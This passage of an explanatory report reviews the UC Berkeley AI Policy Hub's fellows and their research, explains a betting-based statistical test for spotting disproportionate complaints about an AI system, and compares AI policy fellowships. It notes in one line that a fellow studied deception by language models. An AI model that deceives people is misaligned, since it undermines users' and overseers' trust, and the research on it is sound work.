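They also warn that synthetic data can make a dataset look more diverse than it is. Microsoft's FaceSynthetics contains 100,000 artificial people derived from 511 scans, of which only 30 were of Black men. In Norman's earlier project, a commercial tool produced mostly white faces when asked for faces of random races. However, Whitney and Norman think synthetic data could be useful if the communities it represents created it.

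Legal scholars disagree about how far the remedy of model deletion should go. Wilf-Townsend (2024), in *Ordering Model Deletion*, argues that it would often be disproportionate, for example in the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI. Christina Lee, in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, objects that regulators and litigants now seek deletion when a model's use causes harm, even if the model was created lawfully. If the fault lies in how a company uses a model, an order to stop that use might be enough.

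The FTC had been using the remedy for three years when Whitney's fellowship began, so its use is not evidence that anyone adopted Whitney's research. There is evidence that the FTC influenced the research. Whitney had been an intern at the agency, and according to the paper, one author's experience there guided the legal analysis. It is unclear whether the FTC has since changed its approach to synthetic data.

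### Finding a pattern in individual complaints

Jin and Whitney both studied harms that a lawyer or regulator already suspected. But when a bank's software turns someone down for a loan, that person sees only one rejection and can't tell whether it was part of a pattern. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a database where people report bad experiences with a particular system, and a statistical test to find groups that report disproportionately often. The Hub funded Dai in 2023–24, and that year's symposium included a talk on what CITRIS described as "collective action for algorithmic accountability".

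The test compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who used the system. Suppose a group makes up 10% of a bank's applicants, and the people running the database want an alarm if the group's share of reports is really more than one and a half times that, or 15%. One version of the test works like a series of bets. Start with $1. Each time a report comes from the group, the money grows by 85%, and each time it comes from someone else, the money shrinks by 15%. If the group's true share of reports is exactly 15%, the bet is fair, because the money stays the same on average:

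0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1

If 30 of the first 100 reports come from the group, the $1 grows to 1.85³⁰ × 0.85⁷⁰, or about $1,190. If only 15 do, it shrinks to about one cent.

A fair bet has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever turning $1 into $10, however long it runs. So if the database's managers were watching only this group and could accept a 10% risk of a false alarm, they could raise the alarm at $10. For 20 groups, they would wait for $200 to keep the total risk at 10%. They can check after every report, whereas repeated checks with an ordinary statistical test would produce more and more false alarms. The actual method also changes the size of the bet as reports arrive.

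A high share of reports doesn't prove a high rate of harm, because some groups may complain more readily. Dai and colleagues separate the two with a simple relation:

share of reports ÷ share of applicants = relative rate of harm × relative number of reports per harm

In the example, the alarm means the left side is at least 1.5. If the group files at most 25% more reports per harm than average, its members suffer harm at least 1.5 ÷ 1.25 = 1.2 times as often as the average applicant.

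The team first tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. The vaccines are now known to have raised this risk in young men. The researchers replayed the reports that a US government database received in 2021, in their original order, and divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. They set the alarm for groups whose share of the reports was twice their share of vaccinated people. The betting test picked out men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. Studies later confirmed that young men were the worst affected, so the test might have found the pattern sooner, although the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis.

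The second trial used 2019 records of mortgage applications to three large US lenders. The harm in this trial was being rejected despite having a healthy level of debt relative to income. No complaints database existed, so the team simulated one under different assumptions about who would report. The table gives averages over 100 simulations of the betting test, with 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. "Actual risk" is how often members of the first group the test flagged suffered the harm, compared with the average applicant.

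| Who reports | Reports before an alarm set at 1.2 times a group's share | Actual risk | Reports before an alarm set at 1.8 times | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| All rejected applicants | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

A lender with a few hundred complaints could therefore learn something useful, but a stricter alarm would need thousands. The test also worked well in a simulation where most reports came from people whom the bank had good reason to reject. Some groups in that simulation filed up to 2.7 times as many reports per genuine harm as average, so the formula no longer guaranteed that a flagged group had suffered unusual harm, although the flagged groups in fact had.

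Underreporting is a more serious problem than overreporting. If a group is harmed twice as often as average but is half as likely to report each harm, its share of the reports will look normal. This could easily happen to people who don't know about the database, don't speak its language or fear the agency that runs it. An alarm from the test can be a good reason to investigate a system, but the lack of one shouldn't be taken as proof that the system is harmless. The test also takes longer to detect harm to a small group than equal harm to a large one.

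Lawmakers had begun to call for individual reporting before the paper appeared. Dai and colleagues cite two articles of the EU AI Act, a United Nations resolution and a since-repealed executive order by President Biden. Because these came first, they don't show that anyone has adopted the paper's method, but the method offers a way to put such rules into practice. Dai and three co-authors took the idea further in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), where they argue that reporting systems have little wider effect unless someone analyses the reports together.

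Such systems also depend on getting reports. According to the CITRIS Policy Lab, Mengyu Han, a public policy student in the third cohort, studied how to find and document AI incidents so that governments can base their policies on evidence. The best source depends on the purpose. A catalogue of AI accidents from the news can show legislators what kinds of failure occur, but Dai's test requires many reports about one system and a good estimate of who used it. It is unclear which kind of source Han recommended or whether any government has followed the advice.

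### The other five projects

The hosts described the remaining projects only briefly. Zoe Kahn explored how AI systems can behave unexpectedly and harm people and society, according to the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. Zhouyan Liu studied China's technology policy, including digital surveillance and privacy. Janiya Peters studied how artists and other creators resist text-to-image software. Ezinne Nwankwo developed guidance for social service agencies on using data-driven tools responsibly. Laura Pathak looked for ways to give people affected by AI a meaningful say in how it is developed and used.

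## How does the Hub compare with other routes into AI governance?

The AI Policy Hub lasted longer than most AI governance fellowships but was open to far fewer people. Hub fellows stayed enrolled at Berkeley and did research for an academic year. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, both run full-time fellowships of about three months that are meant to move people into policy careers. Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, ran a part-time fellowship for people who already had some professional or academic experience.

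The table compares the Hub's terms with those in IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* and GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, which have both closed to applications. For Mila, the length and supervision come from Mila (2025), which introduced the first fellows, and the pay, hours and entry requirements come from Ogar (2026), *Mila AI Policy Fellowship 2026 (Paid)*, which advertised places in a second group.

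| | AI Policy Hub | IAPS | GovAI, London | Mila |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Berkeley graduate students | People from any background; no policy or technical experience needed | People from any background; no degree requirement | People with a graduate degree and three years' experience |
| Length | One academic year, during a degree | 12 weeks, normally full-time | 12 weeks, full-time | Six months, 15 hours a week |
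| Pay | Not published | $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows; $3,000 extra in Washington or London | £12,000 and travel support | An hourly rate that varied with experience |
| Supervision | Berkeley faculty and staff | Weekly meetings with a mentor and an IAPS manager | A supervisor, with support from research managers | One or more Mila researchers, with support from policy staff |
| Expected output | Research, policy recommendations and a symposium talk | A publishable report or practical policy work, and a final presentation | A report, article, opinion piece or blog post | Policy briefs and public events |
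| Help finding a job | Introductions to policymakers | Weekly coaching that covers careers; money for some career changes | Career discussions with staff and contacts | None advertised |

Mila's fellowship is no longer an option. Mila's *AI Policy Fellowship Publications* describes the programme as concluded and profiles only the 13 people in the first group, so the second group probably never started.

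GovAI also runs a version of its fellowship in Washington. It pays $21,000, according to GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, the same as an ordinary IAPS fellow receives in that city. ERA, a similar programme in Cambridge, England, pays £10,000 for ten weeks of work on catastrophic risks from AI.

### A year of research or three months of policy work

A three-month fellowship leaves about ten weeks for the project. GovAI's fellows spend the first two weeks exploring the field before they settle on a proposal, and IAPS's fellows spend them at training and events in Washington. Ten weeks would have been too short for Angela Jin's study of forensic software, which involved interviews over nine months and was published the following year.

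The Hub's fellows didn't necessarily work more hours than people in a twelve-week full-time program, though. Twelve weeks at 40 hours a week is 480 hours, and a Hub fellow would have matched that by working about 15 hours a week from September to April. But some kinds of research take months regardless of weekly hours, because public defenders take time to answer emails, for example, or because a first experiment often fails.

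Faculty supervision also suited the fellows' technical projects, because a specialist is more likely than a policy adviser to notice a subtle error in a cryptographic proof or a statistical test. Peer review adds a check by people who had no part in the work. The short fellowships have specialists too, which narrows the difference. IAPS's mentors in 2026 included Mauricio Baker, who researches how countries could verify each other's compliance with AI agreements, and GovAI's fellows can aim for a journal article.

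Academic research is slow. Jessica Dai was a Hub fellow in 2023–24, but the paper on finding patterns in individual complaints didn't appear until 2025. A legislator who has to vote on a bill next month can't wait that long. IAPS fellows usually join work their supervisors are already doing, so somebody is often waiting for the result. For example, Yvette Bourcicot, a former senior civilian official in the US Army, worked with The Future Society, a policy organisation, to help put state AI safety laws into effect.

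Most IAPS fellows have less choice over what they study, because IAPS accepts only a limited number of independent projects in each group. The Hub's fellows seem to have brought their own topics. GovAI's research track is closer to the Hub, since its fellows choose their subject.

Ten weeks is probably also a bit short for many of the projects. More than half of IAPS's last group extended their fellowships by 4 to 12 weeks, although some may have stayed because they had no job to go to yet.

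Mila tried to fit policy research around its fellows' jobs. At 15 hours a week for six months, the fellowship came to about 390 hours, somewhat less than at IAPS or GovAI. Four of the 13 fellows have publications in Mila's collection of the programme's work. Others may have published elsewhere or produced other kinds of work, but part-time research is easy to put off when you also have a job.

### Who can get in

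The Hub took six people a year, all from one university, while IAPS expects to take up to 45 in spring 2027. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists 28 people, including a second-year undergraduate, a Marine Corps pilot, a German local politician and a former assistant director-general of UNESCO. At least ten were students. GovAI's London fellowship can sponsor a visa, while the Washington programmes require fellows to have the right to work in the United States. IAPS lets people work remotely from many countries after the first two weeks.

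These programmes are open to more people, but they are not necessarily easy to get into. GovAI's applicants complete a written application, a reasoning test, a paid work test and an interview. Neither organisation's advert gives an acceptance rate, and the Hub's hosts didn't give one either, so it is impossible to say which was hardest to get into.

Timing is another obstacle for students. The IAPS and GovAI fellowships in early 2027 overlap with Berkeley's spring term, so a doctoral student would probably need leave from teaching or classes. GovAI's summer fellowship, scheduled for 7 June to 27 August 2027, avoids that problem. A student could have spent a year at the Hub and then applied to GovAI for the summer, combining a long research project with an introduction to the people who hire for policy jobs.

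A university can also build that combination into one programme. In 2025, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI gave graduate students a spring course followed by about ten weeks in Washington. According to Stanford HAI's *Tech Ethics & Policy Summer Fellowships*, the students received $10,000, housing, airfare and a policy mentor. Like the Hub, the programme admitted only its own university's students, but it placed them in policy organisations.

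A project's subject matters as much as the timetable when choosing a programme. IAPS lists chip export controls, verification technology and AI-enabled cyberattacks as its main policy fields. Guru Vamsi Policharla's work on proving how a company trained a model would fit there, but Janiya Peters's research on artists who resist image generators probably wouldn't. Mila's programme covered a broader range of themes, including climate and Indigenous rights, and one of its fellows studied how AI-driven data could help humanitarian agencies respond to climate shocks in eastern Africa. Now that Mila's programme has closed, a student who studies the everyday harms of AI has fewer options than one who studies catastrophic risk.

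### Help with finding a job

IAPS and GovAI both treat preparing fellows for their next job as part of the fellowship. IAPS coaches its fellows every week and lists RAND, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Progress among the places that have hired them. Dave Banerjee wrote a report for IAPS on protecting AI systems from tampering and then became a researcher there. GovAI says its alumni have worked in the British, American and EU governments, at leading AI companies and at several universities.

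These lists show that fellows can get these jobs, but neither organisation gives the share of its fellows who found work in AI governance. It is still plausible that a short fellowship leads more directly to a policy job, because its fellows spend three months among people who hire for such jobs, while a doctoral student mostly meets other academics.

People can also enter AI governance through work other than research. GovAI lists operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and people who work directly with policymakers among the most sought-after workers in the field. Its applied track trains people for such jobs through projects proposed by outside organisations, including the UK's AI Security Institute. IAPS also has an applied track. The Hub had no equivalent, since every fellow did a research project. That matters little for someone who wants to be a professor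 or a technical adviser, but a computer science paper may be an inefficient way to start for someone who wants to run a policy organisation.

GovAI also offers a one-year Research Scholar post, which is closer in length to the Hub's fellowship. Scholars can do policy, social or technical research, and some have worked in governments on secondment. The post isn't tied to a degree, but GovAI isn't currently taking applications for it.

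### Where the Hub's fellows went

Marwa Abdulhai, who studied deception by language models, is the only one of the 18 Hub fellows whose current post is confirmed. Abdulhai recently completed a doctorate at Berkeley and is a 2026–27 fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. According to the center's *BKC Welcomes 2026-27 Fellows*, Abdulhai will study how people can keep their agency when AI acts for them, for example in negotiations.

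One fellow is in academia. The current jobs of the other 17 haven't been checked, so there is no count yet of how many work in universities, government, policy organisations or AI companies. The CITRIS retrospective doesn't include where any of them went. Many may be easy to trace through public profiles, and some are probably still finishing their doctorates at Berkeley.

Even a full list of fellows' jobs wouldn't show what the Hub achieved. The directors presumably chose promising students, most of whom were already in strong doctoral programmes, and many would have found good jobs without the Hub. Sabriya Alam, another Berkeley computer scientist, joined the Berkman Klein Center in the same year as Abdulhai without having been a Hub fellow. This doesn't show that the Hub made no difference to Abdulhai, but it does show that a Berkeley student could get there without it.

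A better test would compare the fellows with students who applied and narrowly missed out. The hosts haven't published such a comparison, and with only 18 fellows it would detect only a large effect. Suppose six of the 18 fellows went into policy work, compared with three of 18 unsuccessful applicants. Even if the Hub had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 44% of the time.

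The short fellowships have the same weakness. Ben Carroll already worked on national security policy at the UK AI Security Institute when IAPS listed him as a 2026 fellow, so a later government job would be little evidence of what IAPS's training achieved. Calvin Duff had completed GovAI's winter fellowship before joining IAPS, and had spent a decade at the British Foreign Office. If Duff moves into AI policy for good, all three organisations could count it as a success.

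### What Berkeley students can do now

Since the Hub's last cohort finished, CITRIS has offered a short course, placements in state government and a graduate course. CITRIS doesn't describe any of them as the Hub's successor, and none gives a student a year of supported research.

The short course, on how to govern online platforms and AI, ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Graduate students from all four CITRIS campuses could apply. CITRIS's *Apply now* notice promised nine meetings, a group project and $1,000 towards travel and participation. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, Omidyar Network and TechEquity coached the students on their projects. The students worked on online safety, worker monitoring and prices set by algorithms.

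On 3 February 2026, the students presented their proposals in Sacramento to staff from three committees of the state legislature, two dealing with privacy and consumer protection and one with spending. CITRIS reported that the staff told them how relevant and feasible the proposals were. This account is more specific than anything the Hub's hosts published about policymakers at their symposia, but it doesn't say whether any proposal went further. Soon after the event, several students said the course had made them more likely to seek a career related to public service, though their later jobs would be better evidence of its effect.

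The state placements are more like a job. In spring 2026, undergraduates and graduate students worked about ten hours a week for the California Department of Technology and other agencies. CITRIS's *Apply now* notice offered $25 an hour from January to May, or roughly $5,000 in total. Most of the work was remote. According to CITRIS's *Shaping California's Digital Future*, students joined teams working on data services, cybersecurity, responsible AI and digital identity, and attended workshops on leadership, communication and project management.

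In July 2026, CITRIS advertised a semester-long graduate course, EECS 290, for up to 30 students from engineering, law, policy and the social sciences. It covers how companies moderate content, how engineers evaluate AI models, who is liable for harm, and what AI regulators could learn from aviation. The *Apply now* notice describes assignments such as proposing how a high-risk AI system could earn certification. CITRIS had expected to repeat the short course that autumn, but EECS 290 may have replaced it, since two of the same people lead both.

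A student looking for a place in December 2026 may have to wait. Applications for EECS 290 were due to close when the semester began. CITRIS posted a call for 2026–27 state placements on 28 October, but the previous year's call was open for only eight days.

For someone who wants to know how government works, a placement is probably better preparation than the Hub was. A student who helps an agency with its digital identity system will learn about budgets, old software and legal limits that rarely come up in a doctoral programme. But the agency chooses the problems the student works on. A state technology department is unlikely to ask a student to find out whether police are hiding their use of facial recognition, or whether a regulator's preferred penalty has a loophole. Jin and Cedric Whitney could investigate those questions at the Hub because they didn't work for the institutions they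 were criticising.
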